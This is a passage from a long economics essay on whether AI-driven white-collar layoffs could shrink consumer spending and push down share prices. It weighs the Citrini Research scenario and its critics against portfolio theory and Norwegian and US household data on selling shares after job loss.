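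The AI investment boom can raise total profits for a while even if AI replaces no workers. A company that sells $10 billion of chips counts the revenue at once, while the company that buys them spreads the cost over several years. Profits have also grown quickly in industries where AI is an unlikely explanation. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels, compared with 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in information. The economy grew 53.5% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

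Several commentators doubt that profits can keep growing faster than the economy. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, points out that profits are about twice their historical average as a share of output, and Estrada (2026), in *Record corporate profits*, also questions whether they can stay so high. EconoTimes reports that profits grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter while the economy grew by 6%. At those rates, profits would exceed half of all output within about nine years. Voters might not tolerate much of this growth, and a higher tax on profits would take back part of shareholders' gains. Phillips (2026), in *A golden age of corporate profits*, suggests that the boom may already be adding to the electorate's sour mood.

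Investors have also begun to single out companies they expect AI to hurt. PIMCO describes sharp falls in the value of shares and loans in the sectors most exposed to AI. It looked at 37 large American companies with high potential exposure whose shares had recently fallen by at least 10%. Earlier research suggests that companies cut about 1% of their jobs for every 10% fall in their share price, and on that basis PIMCO estimates that the declines could lead to layoffs of nearly 90,000 American workers. Those layoffs would follow from lower expected profits, so shareholders would have no gain to offset any selling by the displaced workers.

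## Whether lost wages would shrink spending and profits

Suppose the claims manager used to spend $80,000 a year after tax and saving. The $4,000 a month she withdraws from her retirement account leaves her about $40,000 a year after tax and the penalty, so shops, restaurants and airlines lose about $40,000 a year in sales. The insurer loses very little of this revenue, because she spent little of that money on its policies. But if thousands of employers do the same, each loses sales because of the others' layoffs, and profits could fall across the economy. Share prices would then fall even if no displaced worker sold shares.

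### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research published the best-known version of this argument on February 22, 2026. Alap Shah, an investor, supplied the idea and helped develop it. The memo is written as if in June 2028, looking back on a crisis that AI caused by working well. Citrini describes it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, profits rise at first. In 2026 companies use AI coding agents to build software they used to rent, or get a discount by threatening to. They lay off office workers, earnings beat forecasts, and the S&P 500 nears 8,000 in October. Software suppliers suffer first. ServiceNow charges by the user, so clients that cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licenses. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI.

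In the scenario, weak sales give companies a reason to spend more on AI, even though companies usually invest less when sales weaken. Spending more on AI saves them money because it replaces a larger expense, their employees' pay. For example, a company that once spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

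In early 2027 consumers start letting AI agents shop for them. The agents compare every price and switch insurers each year, so delivery apps, card companies and real estate agents lose much of their fee income. More layoffs follow. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her pushes down other drivers' pay.

Citrini expects these job losses to hurt sales more than job losses usually do, because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

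Debt then turns the recession into a market crash in November 2027, after software companies default on loans from private credit funds and life insurers turn out to hold many of those loans. By June 2028 home prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year earlier, and lenders have begun to doubt the mortgages of borrowers with excellent credit. Unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. Withdrawals from 401(k)s come up only in passing, as an early sign that households were struggling to pay their mortgages.

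Share prices could fall that far without any selling pressure. In the formula P = D/(r − g), a 15% drop in payouts combined with a rise in r − g from 4% to 5.5% lowers the price by 38%.

### The market's reaction and the first markers

On Monday, February 23, the next trading day, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821 points, or 1.7%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributed the drop first to the president's new 15% tariffs and second to fear of AI.

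The falls in particular shares match the memo more closely. DoorDash, one of its main examples, lost more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore, which mentioned Citrini by name. American Express fell 7.2% and Capital One 8.8%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributed the drop in payment companies to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is Citrini's argument. IBM fell 13% for a separate reason, Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernize old programs that run mainly on IBM machines. Investors had also been selling shares of companies that AI seemed likely to hurt before the memo appeared, which pushed the S&P 500 down 1.6% on February 12, according to Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). The memo probably had a large effect on a few shares but little effect on the whole market.

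Some of the scenario's dates have now passed. Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026, the highest since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The bond yield and share price figures below come from two 24/7 Wall St. articles, *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.15%, Tightening the Squeeze on Borrowers* (2026) and *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

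| Marker | Citrini scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, October 2026 | Close to 8,000 | 7,748 on October 21 |
| Job openings, October 2026 | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| 10-year Treasury yield, from late 2026 | Falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months | 5.15% in October, 5.06% in early December |

Citrini was nearly right about the boom in share prices but wrong about the early signs of trouble. The bond yield is the weaker test, because other things besides a slump in spending also move it. *Wall Street Confronts Prospect of New Era After Treasury Yield Hits 5%* (Goldfarb, 2026) attributed its rise above 5% in September mainly to a war and fear of higher energy prices. But by December, stronger jobs data were helping to push it up, according to *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026).

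Job openings are a more direct test of Citrini's scenario, in which openings for office workers collapse while those in construction and health care hold up. But the total of 7.7 million openings combines these groups. The scenario places the crisis in 2027 and 2028. The next developments to check are two quarters of shrinking output by the middle of 2027 and 487,000 new unemployment claims in the third quarter.

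### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that managers who believed the memo would still lay off workers, even if all of them saw the slump coming and knew they risked losing their own customers.

Their model has several identical companies that share one market. Total spending on their products is a fixed amount from outside the industry plus a constant fraction of what its workers earn. Displaced workers recover part of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and the industry loses the sales that the rest would have paid for. For each automated job, the lost sales are:

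ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, η is the fraction of lost pay that the worker recovers, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products.

Suppose, using the proportions in one of the paper's examples, that a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do her job for $30,000. The company saves $70,000 by replacing her. She recovers 30% of her pay, so her income falls by $70,000. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the company that laid her off loses $3,500 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31,500.

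Each further job is harder to automate than the last. A company acting alone keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $66,500, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. If the ten companies decided together, they would count the whole $35,000 of lost sales and stop when the cost of automating the next job reached $35,000. With the paper's standard value for how quickly that cost rises, each company automates 66.5% of its jobs, although they would all earn the most at 35%. A company that holds back on its own still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it also gives up the savings. The problem gets worse with more competitors, because each bears a smaller part of the loss, and disappears under a monopoly.

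The model's main result is that workers and shareholders both end up worse off than if the companies had automated less. Share prices, however, depend on whether profits rise or fall from their current level, and either can happen in the model. The table applies the model's formulas to the same ten companies.

| Lost pay that displaced workers recover | Jobs automated | Change in yearly profit per original job | Change if companies decided together |
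|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | −$8,100 | +$2,000 |
| 30% | 66.5% | +$1,200 | +$6,100 |
| 60% | 68% | +$10,900 | +$12,500 |

When displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, as in the example, companies give up most of the possible gain from automating but still earn slightly more than before. Profits fall below their old level only when workers recover less than about 26%. Citrini's product manager, whose pay drops from $180,000 to $45,000, recovers 25%.

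The basic model also assumes that shareholders spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some profits return as spending, the excess automation shrinks. Giving workers a stake in their employer's profits has a similar effect. A universal basic income would support spending but leave each company's reason to automate unchanged. Of the remedies in the model, only a tax on each automated job eliminates the excess automation completely.

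Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to work out when such a process would run out of control. (Chen is an engineer at New York University, not the Federal Reserve economist who wrote *Hedging the Singularity*.) The paper adds two factors that slow Citrini's spiral. Companies adopt AI gradually, and AI creates some new jobs. Depending on how fast each happens, the labor share holds steady, settles at a lower level or collapses. Chen calls the exercise a stress test and lists eleven predictions, with the evidence that would refute each one.

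The tests so far provide little evidence about whether a collapse will happen. Chen shows that the labor share and the rate at which money changes hands have both declined over the long run, and finds early signs that pay in occupations exposed to AI is slipping relative to pay elsewhere, but mild displacement would produce the same pattern. The formula in the March 2026 proof also contradicts Chen's conclusion that a strong enough push to replace workers makes the labor share collapse, because in the formula a stronger push makes the labor share more stable.

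Chen remarks that companies may stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and that jobs they never create do not show up in unemployment claims. Job openings are therefore a sensible place to look for early damage, and the October total shows none.

### Who would spend the savings

The insurer used to pay $126,000 for the claims manager. The software supplier now receives $30,000 of that and the insurer keeps the other $96,000, so all of it is still income to someone. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research based his reply to Citrini on this point, according to *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026). He argued that production generates income and that the income must go to someone, "who is likely to spend it".

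The claims manager has cut her spending by $40,000. Total spending holds up only if the supplier, the insurer, their owners and the government together spend or invest an extra $40,000 of the $126,000, or nearly a third. Sales fall if they use more than the remaining $86,000 to pay off debt or buy existing shares and bonds, and the sellers don't spend the proceeds.

MacDonell answers that the Federal Reserve could then cut interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and spend. Rates have risen since, which gives the Fed more room to cut, although inflation might make it slow to do so. Fornaro and Wolf, two economists who have modeled AI's effect on monetary policy, warn that weak demand could lower the interest rate the economy needs so far that the central bank reaches zero and cannot cut further.

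Two days after the memo, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made a broader case in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He points out that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, because output is by definition their sum. Citrini's scenario, in which output surges while total demand collapses, therefore can't happen.

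This is true, but it doesn't mean that output will rise. If companies can't sell what they make, they produce less, and both sides of the sum shrink. That is roughly what happens in Citrini's story, where output grows during the investment boom of 2026 and shrinks in 2027.

Flight's better argument is that companies can reinvest their profits or pay them out, and governments can tax them, though he concedes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. AI investment was an obvious outlet for profits in February 2026, when it was running at about $650 billion, or 2% of US output. His argument depends on companies finding enough projects to keep investing on that scale. They might not if their customers were getting poorer, although in Citrini's scenario they keep building data centers anyway.

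Flight also expects the cost of computing to slow automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies now use. The extra demand would raise its price, and people would remain cheaper for some tasks. He says a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labor, no government response, very little new investment and no shortage of computing power. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, profits can fall when companies automate about two thirds of jobs, which suggests that Flight's list is too demanding. But that result assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products and that displaced workers recover less than about a quarter of their pay.

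In *Good Things Are Good*, the political and economic commentator Josh Barro describes a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs while AI undercuts middlemen. They pay less for insurance and travel, and less to buy a house. They spend the savings on a renovation, a newer car or more weeks of summer camp, which creates work for other people. Barro notes that even with unemployment at 10.2%, the great majority of workers are in the nurses' position.

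If the nurses save $4,000 on fees, the middlemen lose $4,000 of income and the builders who renovate the house gain it. Total spending is unchanged as long as the nurses spend the money. Citrini counters that people who still have jobs save more because they fear they will be next to lose them. Barro does not address that possibility. If the nurses put the $4,000 in the bank, nothing offsets the middlemen's loss until someone borrows the money and spends it.

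In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman accepts that investors and workers hurt by AI would spend less, but he expects lower prices to raise other people's real incomes and lead them to spend more. He can't think of a case in which technological disruption caused a general economic crisis. Streaming wiped out video rental stores without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. He thinks AI could cause a slump only if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, and he sees no evidence for that.

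Krugman's condition is close to what Citrini's memo describes, since its displaced workers have large mortgages and its software companies have borrowed heavily. He is right that the memo offers no evidence that these debts are large enough. But spending also falls if the losers have no debts and the winners save most of what they gain, as rich shareholders might.

In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports it as a point in Citrini's favor, because profits are again gaining on wages. The pause does show that workers can miss out on growth for decades. But output kept rising, so weak wages did not by themselves cause demand to collapse, which gives Citrini's critics some support.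 Wages in Citrini's scenario, however, fall much faster, over about two years.

### What the replies imply for share prices

Krugman and Barro argue that total spending would hold up, but their reasoning weakens the case for higher share prices. If the insurer passes its $96,000 saving on through lower premiums, policyholders can spend the money and sales hold up, but the insurer's profit doesn't rise. If it keeps the $96,000, its profit rises, and sales across the economy depend on what its owners do with the money. For share prices to rise across the market, companies have to keep much of the saving, and they or their shareholders have to spend or invest a good part of it.

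A few weeks after the memo appeared, the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked its panel of finance professors whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed, according to the center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The question did not cover consumer spending or the market as a whole, so the result is at most indirect evidence against Citrini.

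The comments in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Stock Prices* are mostly about competition. John Campbell of Harvard expected share prices to fall only if AI destroyed what made these companies valuable to customers. If the companies used AI to cut costs and kept their customers, they could cut jobs without hurting shareholders. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia predicted that white-collar employers as a group would be worth more because productivity would rise and wage bills would fall. Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago thought the effects on the whole economy were unclear, and Anil Kashyap, also of Chicago, objected that large organizations could not change nearly as fast as Citrini assumed.

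Displaced workers' share sales would also support spending. Every dollar the claims manager takes from her 401(k) and spends becomes revenue for some company. If she sold no shares and had no other savings, she would have to cut her spending by another $40,000 a year. Heavy selling would therefore soften the fall in profits. A forecast that assumes displaced workers will both replace their whole salary by selling shares and stop spending counts the same lost pay twice.

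## How much displaced households would sell

Carson Block assumes that displaced households would sell shares but does not estimate how much. Two estimates are available, one from economic theory about what a sensible household would do after losing its income and one from Norwegian and US tax records of what people actually did. For workers who never recover their old pay, the theory predicts far more selling than the records show.

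### Living on savings

Life-cycle theory, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s, assumes that people want a steady standard of living. They save while they are earning and draw on those savings when they are not. How much they can afford to spend this year therefore depends on their expected future earnings as well as this year's pay.

Suppose the claims manager, who is 48, has $500,000 saved. She expects to earn $120,000 a year until she is 65, and then to collect $30,000 a year in Social Security until she dies at 88. Before taxes and interest, she has $3.23 million to spend over 40 years, or about $81,000 a year. That is close to the $80,000 she spent before the layoff. The table shows the same calculation for three kinds of job loss, without severance pay or unemployment benefits.

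| What happens to her pay | Yearly spending she can afford | Yearly withdrawals from savings before 65 |
|---|---|---|
| None for two years, then her old salary | $75,000 | $75,000, for two years only |
| 80% lower until she is 65 | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| None ever again | $30,000 | $30,000 |

A displaced worker withdraws the most per year when she expects to get her old salary back. A two-year gap costs her only $6,000 a year when spread over the rest of her life, so she has little reason to change how she lives. If her occupation has disappeared, she has to cut her spending by half or more at once, because her savings must last much longer.

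Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2012), in *Saving and Portfolio Allocation Before and After Job Loss*, reach the same conclusion with a small mathematical model in which an unemployed household spends more of its savings when it thinks it is more likely to be back in work in the next period. This weakens Block's argument. He expects displaced workers to have great trouble finding comparable jobs, and workers who share that expectation should be the most careful with their savings.

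### How much to keep in stocks

A lasting loss of pay gives a household another reason to sell, because it can no longer afford to take as much risk. In 1969 Robert Merton showed that, under simple assumptions, an investor with no earnings from work should always keep the same fraction of her wealth in stocks. Later work by Merton and others, including Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992), in *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, added earnings. If those earnings are completely safe and the worker cannot change her hours, the best share of savings to hold in stocks is:

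(μ − r)/(γσ²) × (W + H)/W

Here μ is the expected yearly return on stocks, and r is the interest rate on safe bonds, although in the share price formula r was the discount rate. The equity premium, μ − r, is the extra return that stocks offer over bonds. The volatility of stocks, σ, is the standard deviation of their yearly return. γ measures how much the household dislikes risk. If γ is 5, a household that has to cut its spending by 1% values an extra dollar about 5% more. W is the household's savings, and H is its human capital, the present value of its future earnings from work.

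The first fraction is Merton's rule for someone without a job. With a 5% equity premium, 18% volatility and a γ of 5, it comes to 0.05/(5 × 0.0324), or about 31%. The second fraction adjusts for earnings. A safe salary resembles a bond that the worker already owns, so she should apply the 31% to her savings and human capital together. Since she can buy stocks only with her savings, stocks have to make up a much larger share of her savings than 31%.

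If the claims manager discounts 17 years of salary at 3.5% a year, her human capital is about $1.5 million. With her $500,000 in savings, her total wealth is about $2 million. Holding 31% of that in stocks would take $617,000, or 123% of her savings. Since she can't easily borrow to buy stocks, she puts all her savings into them.

If AI lowers her pay so much that her human capital falls to $300,000, her total wealth is $800,000. She should still hold 31% of that in stocks, which is $247,000, or 49% of her savings. She should therefore sell $253,000 of stocks, about half of what she owns, in addition to any she sells to cover living costs.

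| What happens to her pay | Human capital | Share of savings to hold in stocks, by the formula | Stocks she sells at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her job | $1.5 million | 123% | None |
| None for two years, then her old salary | $1.27 million | 109% | None |
| 25% lower for good | $1.125 million | 100% | None |
| 50% lower for good | $750,000 | 77% | $114,000 |
| 80% lower for good | $300,000 | 49% | $253,000 |
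| None ever again | $0 | 31% | $346,000 |

She sells nothing until she has lost more than a quarter of her human capital, because before the loss the formula called for more stocks than she could buy. Even a long spell of unemployment would be too small a loss to make her sell if she then returned to her old pay. Citrini's product manager, whose pay fell by 75%, would have to sell nearly half her stocks if she had the same savings and number of working years ahead.

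The amounts also depend on what she owned at the start. Many people her age hold both stocks and bonds. If she had $375,000 in stocks and $125,000 in bonds, she would sell nothing after a 50% pay cut and $128,000 after an 80% cut.

A worker who moves money from stocks to bonds inside her retirement account pays no tax or penalty, can wait for a better price, and does it only once. If she is forced to sell to pay the mortgage, she has to keep selling every month and take the money out of the account.

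Adding her rebalancing sales to her withdrawals can overstate how much stock she sells. After she moves $253,000 into bonds, she can take most of her withdrawals from the bonds. For every $48,000 she withdraws, the formula lowers the amount she should hold in stocks by only about $15,000. Rebalancing therefore brings forward some of the stock sales she would otherwise have made over several years.

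Bodie and his co-authors were mainly interested in workers who can change how much they work. Someone who can take on extra hours or retire later has a way to recover from a bad year in the market, so she can take more risk with her savings. Bodie and colleagues suggest this is a reason young people may reasonably take more investment risk than old people. A displaced worker loses the option to work more along with her salary, so she may want even fewer stocks than the formula gives.

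### When workers fear a lasting loss

The formula assumes that earnings are certain until they disappear, but workers who see a layoff coming may adjust earlier. Bagliano, Fugazza and Nicodano (2019), in *Life-Cycle Portfolios, Unemployment and Human Capital Loss*, calculated how the risk of losing pay affects the best choice of investments throughout a working life.

In the model, which uses American data, an employed worker has a 4% chance of losing her job each year. Of those who lose their jobs, 85% are back at work a year later. The rest become long-term unemployed, and each year a third of them find work. Benefits replace 30% of normal pay in the first year and 10% after that. The crucial assumption is that two years without work permanently lower a person's earning power by 25%.

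Without unemployment risk, workers in the model hold nearly all their savings in stocks when young and about 80% at retirement. Adding unemployment that causes no lasting damage barely changes these shares. But when long-term unemployment permanently lowers later pay, the best share in stocks falls to between 55% and 65% at every age. Even if the permanent loss is only 15%, the best share averages about 70%. Only 1.7% of workers are long-term unemployed at any time, so a small chance of lasting damage greatly reduces how much people who still have jobs invest in stocks.

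If office workers came to believe that AI had created such a risk, many could decide that they owned too many shares. This selling would come from people who still had jobs, and they far outnumber displaced workers. But the model does not imply that all of them would sell. Bagliano and colleagues attribute the lower share in stocks to extra saving. Workers in their model who face this risk save much more, so 60% of their savings may be more dollars of stocks than 90% of a smaller amount. A worker could reach the new mix without selling anything by putting her next few years of contributions into bonds, though the stock market would lose her purchases.

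### Pay that moves with share prices

A salary does not always resemble a bond. The pay of a software engineer who receives company shares, or of a banker whose bonus depends on the market, behaves partly like stocks. If θ is the proportion of human capital that does so, the worker already has θH invested in the stock market through her job. She should subtract it from the amount she would otherwise hold:

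stocks to hold, in dollars = 0.31 × (W + H) − θH

If θ is 0.3, a worker with $500,000 in savings and $1.5 million in human capital should own only about $167,000 of stocks. When her human capital falls to $300,000, the target falls to $157,000, so she sells just $10,000. Losing her job has already removed a large part of her exposure to the stock market, so she has little need to sell her stocks.

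Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle when the Stock and Labor Markets are Cointegrated*, argue that most people's pay moves with dividends in the long run. "Cointegrated" means that wages and dividends can drift apart for some years but eventually come back together. In the main version of their model, most of a gap between them closes in six or seven years. A 25-year-old has decades of pay that will rise and fall with dividends, so she should own no stocks. A 58-year-old will retire before a change in dividends has much effect on her pay, so her salary is more like a bond. Stockholdings in the model are highest about seven years before retirement.

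The evidence for this link is moderate. Benzoni and colleagues find it in American data from 1929 to 2004, but the data from after the Second World War are not enough on their own to establish it. The advice to young workers also depends on their risk aversion, γ. It is to avoid stocks if γ is 5 and to invest heavily in them if γ is 3.

AI might break the link. Benzoni and colleagues believe in it partly because, without it, the labor share would eventually approach zero or 100%, which they consider implausible. But people who expect AI to replace most workers are predicting a labor share close to zero. If profits rose because wages fell, θ would be negative, and shares would protect workers against losing their pay, which is the reason for buying AI shares as insurance. With a θ of −0.1, the claims manager would hold $277,000 of stocks after the 80% pay cut instead of $247,000, so she would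 sell somewhat less. Benzoni and colleagues mention research by Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh that found such a negative relation in past data.

According to the theory, a displaced worker with $500,000 in stocks might sell half of them at once or none, depending on how long she expects her loss of income to last and how closely her old pay followed the stock market.

### Norwegian households before and after a layoff

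Norway taxes wealth, so its tax authorities record each household's investments every year. It is one of the few places where researchers can track what people do with their shares when they lose a job. Basten and colleagues used these records to study 5,513 couples in which the man, aged 30 to 58, became unemployed between 1999 and 2003. None of the men had been unemployed in the previous four years. The researchers compared each household with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all households in a given year, such as a rise in the stock market. The amounts below are averages in 2004 dollars. The man's income includes unemployment benefits.

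| Year | Man's income | Bonds and bank deposits | Shares and stock funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before job loss | $50,800 | $23,700 | $8,300 |
| One year before | $51,100 | $25,200 | $7,300 |
| Year of job loss | $44,800 | $25,000 | $6,800 |
| Two years after | $47,100 | $23,800 | $6,000 |
| Four years after | $49,800 | $23,300 | $7,700 |

The average household cut its shareholdings by 12% in the two years before the layoff, while its bank deposits and bonds grew. It cut its shareholdings another 18% by the second year after the layoff, but had rebuilt most of them by the fourth.

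To check for a general trend, the researchers assigned a made-up date of job loss to almost 52,000 similar households without any unemployment. Those households' savings hardly changed around that date. The researchers also looked at 1,075 men who lost their jobs when their workplace shrank by at least half in a year. This group is the closest to workers whose department AI has replaced, and it is less likely to include people who lost their jobs because of personal troubles. Their households also sold shares, mostly before the layoff, but the sample is too small for precise estimates.

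These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are much larger. Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2016) put the total loss of after-tax income at about $12,500 in the published version of their study. The average man in the sample was in his early forties and could expect to earn about $700,000, in present value, before he retired. The loss lowers that by about 2%, so the formula predicts that he would reduce his stocks by about the same percentage. The households cut theirs by 28% from the highest point to the lowest. They may have feared a much longer spell without work than most of them had, or they may have needed the money.

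But they sold far too few shares to replace their lost pay. Basten and colleagues found that households used $3,000 of their financial savings in the years after job loss, enough to cover about a quarter of the lost income. They had put aside a third of that $3,000 before the layoff. In the earlier version of the study, shares provided about half of the money, although they made up less than a quarter of the savings. The typical household in the sample owned no shares, so the selling came from a minority who probably had more savings than the rest, and the figures don't show that each household sold its shares before touching its bank account.

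American workers could well sell more than Norwegian workers. Norwegian benefits replaced about 62% of a worker's previous earnings, most households could draw them for at least two years, and jobs were easy to find. American benefits are smaller, and most states stop paying them after 26 weeks. Americans also have more of their savings in shares. Basten and colleagues suggest that where many workers own shares, fear of unemployment could affect financial markets, because people move their savings to safer assets before they lose their jobs.

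### American retirement accounts in the Great Recession

The 401(k) complicates the comparison with Norway because Americans usually owe income tax and a penalty on money they take out to spend. Argento, Bryant and Sabelhaus, in *Early Withdrawals from Retirement Accounts During the Great Recession*, measured how often people took money out anyway. They used about 806,000 tax records from 2004 to 2010 for taxpayers under 55 with a retirement account or workplace pension. They counted only taxable withdrawals, which excludes money moved between retirement accounts.

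In a year when their income held up and their marriage did not end, 10% of these taxpayers made a taxable withdrawal. That share rose to 23% in a year when their income, not counting the withdrawal, fell by more than 10%. A large fall in income more than doubled the chance of a withdrawal, but most people still did not make one.

The best-paid taxpayers reacted least to a fall in income. Among the tenth with the highest average income over three years, the proportion who withdrew money rose from 10% to 17% when their income fell. In the next tenth, it rose from 10% to 26%. The claims manager and many of the workers in Block's forecast would probably belong to one of these two groups. Those workers own most of the shares that displaced workers could sell.

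These percentages probably understate what displaced workers would do, because a fall in pay from $120,000 to $105,000 counts as a large fall in income. People whose income fell by 25% or more were more likely to withdraw money. The researchers did not separately examine people who had lost their whole salary.

The 2010 withdrawal totals are useful because unemployment that year was about as high as it would be if Block's forecast came true. Taxpayers under 55 made $94.8 billion of taxable withdrawals in 2010, up from $77.9 billion in 2007, while the number of unemployed Americans rose by nearly 8 million. Even if the increase in withdrawals came entirely from the unemployed, it was only about $2,200 for each additional unemployed person.

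People under 55 also contributed more to their retirement accounts than they withdrew. Their new contributions fell from 3.4% of labor income in 2007 to 3.2% in 2010, while their withdrawals rose from 1.1% to 1.3%. In 2010, they withdrew about 40 cents for every dollar they contributed. These figures exclude retirees' withdrawals, so net contributions across all retirement accounts were lower.

The timing of withdrawals also matters for share prices. In the study, large falls in income were most common in 2009, but withdrawals kept rising in 2010. After allowing for income and family circumstances, Argento and colleagues found that people were less likely to withdraw money in 2008 and 2009 than in 2010. They suggest that savers may have been reluctant to withdraw after heavy losses. If so, a falling market discourages some of the selling that Block expects to push it down further. Their other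 explanation is that fewer people changed jobs in 2008 and 2009, since workers most often cash out an old account when they change jobs. Mass layoffs would give many people the opportunity to cash out at the same time.

### What households use first

A household that loses its main salary has several ways to pay its bills before it sells shares. Most people who have severance pay or cash in the bank use it first, because doing so costs nothing. The claims manager lived on her severance pay and cash for six months.

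Lower spending appears to be the next largest source. In Norway, savings covered only about a quarter of the lost income, and wives earned only slightly more after their husbands lost their jobs. The researchers think families also put off buying cars and appliances and did more for themselves at home. Very few sold their house.

Borrowing makes sense for people who expect to find work soon. To get $40,000 to live on, the claims manager has to withdraw $48,000 and pay a $4,800 penalty. She would owe income tax on the money eventually anyway. If she instead borrowed the $40,000 at 20% a year, roughly what a credit card might charge, the interest would reach $4,800 in about seven months. After that, selling is cheaper. Credit can therefore delay her sales, but it can't replace a salary she has lost for good, and lenders may turn down an applicant without a job.

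The penalty also deters withdrawals less than it might seem to. Argento and colleagues found that exemptions for hardship, education and other purposes covered about half the money that people under 55 withdrew in 2010. One exemption covers people who agree to withdraw roughly equal amounts for at least five years. It would suit someone who doesn't expect to work again, but would commit her to regular withdrawals whatever happened to share prices.

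Governments can also waive the penalty, as Congress did in 2020 for withdrawals of up to $100,000 by people whom the pandemic had harmed. Contributions to retirement accounts still grew at about their usual rate that year, whereas they had dropped during the Great Recession. Large government payments to households probably helped. If Congress waived the penalty after AI layoffs without replacing lost pay, displaced workers would have an easier time but would also sell more shares.

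### Yearly sales per household

These studies can provide a rough estimate of how much stock a household like the claims manager's would sell because of the job loss in a typical year after the layoff. The household has $500,000 in savings, including $375,000 in shares.

The lowest estimate comes from American withdrawals. The average taxable withdrawal in 2010 was $12,000, or about $18,000 at 2026 prices. A large fall in income raised the chance of making a withdrawal by 13 percentage points, which adds about $2,300 a year for the average household with such a fall. If three quarters of that money was in shares, the household sells about $1,800 of shares a year. Using the figure of $2,200 for each additional unemployed person instead gives share sales of about $2,500.

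The Norwegian study supports higher figures. If the claims manager drew on savings for a quarter of the $80,000 a year she used to spend, and raised half of that by selling shares, she would sell about $10,000 of shares a year. If she instead sold the same proportion of her shares as the Norwegians, who sold 18% over three years, or 6% a year, she would sell about $22,000 a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Shares sold per year |
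|---|---|
| American withdrawals, 2004–2010 | $1,800 to $2,500 |
| Norwegian households, in proportion to lost pay | $10,000 |
| Norwegian households, in proportion to shares owned | $22,000 |
| The claims manager in the original example | $48,000 |

A range of $2,000 to $22,000 a year therefore has some support, and $10,000 is a reasonable figure to work with. The low end is probably too low for workers who lose their whole salary, because it comes from people whose income had often fallen much less and leaves out shares they held outside retirement accounts. The claims manager's $48,000 is more than twice the high end. Some households would sell that much, especially after a year or two without work, but neither country's records suggest that the average household would.

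Rebalancing would add to this, and much of it might happen before the layoffs. If she cut her shareholdings by 12%, as the Norwegians did, she would sell about $45,000 of shares over two years while still earning her full salary. Under the formula, she could sell anything from nothing to more than half of what she owns, but the only households that researchers have followed closely sold amounts near the bottom of that range.

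Her missing contributions are much easier to predict. When she loses her job, she and her employer stop buying $18,000 of shares a year, whatever she does with her savings. If she sells $10,000 a year, her household's yearly swing from buying to selling is $28,000, instead of the $66,000 in the original example. Nearly two thirds of that $28,000 comes from shares she no longer buys.

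## Why retiring baby boomers were expected to depress share prices

When the claims manager loses her job, her household stops buying shares and starts selling them. Most people who save for retirement eventually make the same switch, usually in their sixties. In the 1990s, some Americans worried that share prices would fall when the baby boomers, the unusually large generation born between 1946 and 1964, retired and sold their shares over a period of about twenty years. Economists call this prediction the asset meltdown hypothesis. It is the closest precedent for a forecast that selling by displaced workers will push prices down.

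### The fear in the 1990s

*Pop! Goes the Market?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May 1996, described a hypothetical stock market crash in 2011, the year the oldest boomers would turn 65. In the story, boomers' buying has lifted the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 5,700 to above 35,000. Then 75 million boomers begin to sell, and the 49 million members of Generation X are unable or unwilling to buy so many shares. The Dow drops to 25,000, and experts warn that it could reach 10,000.

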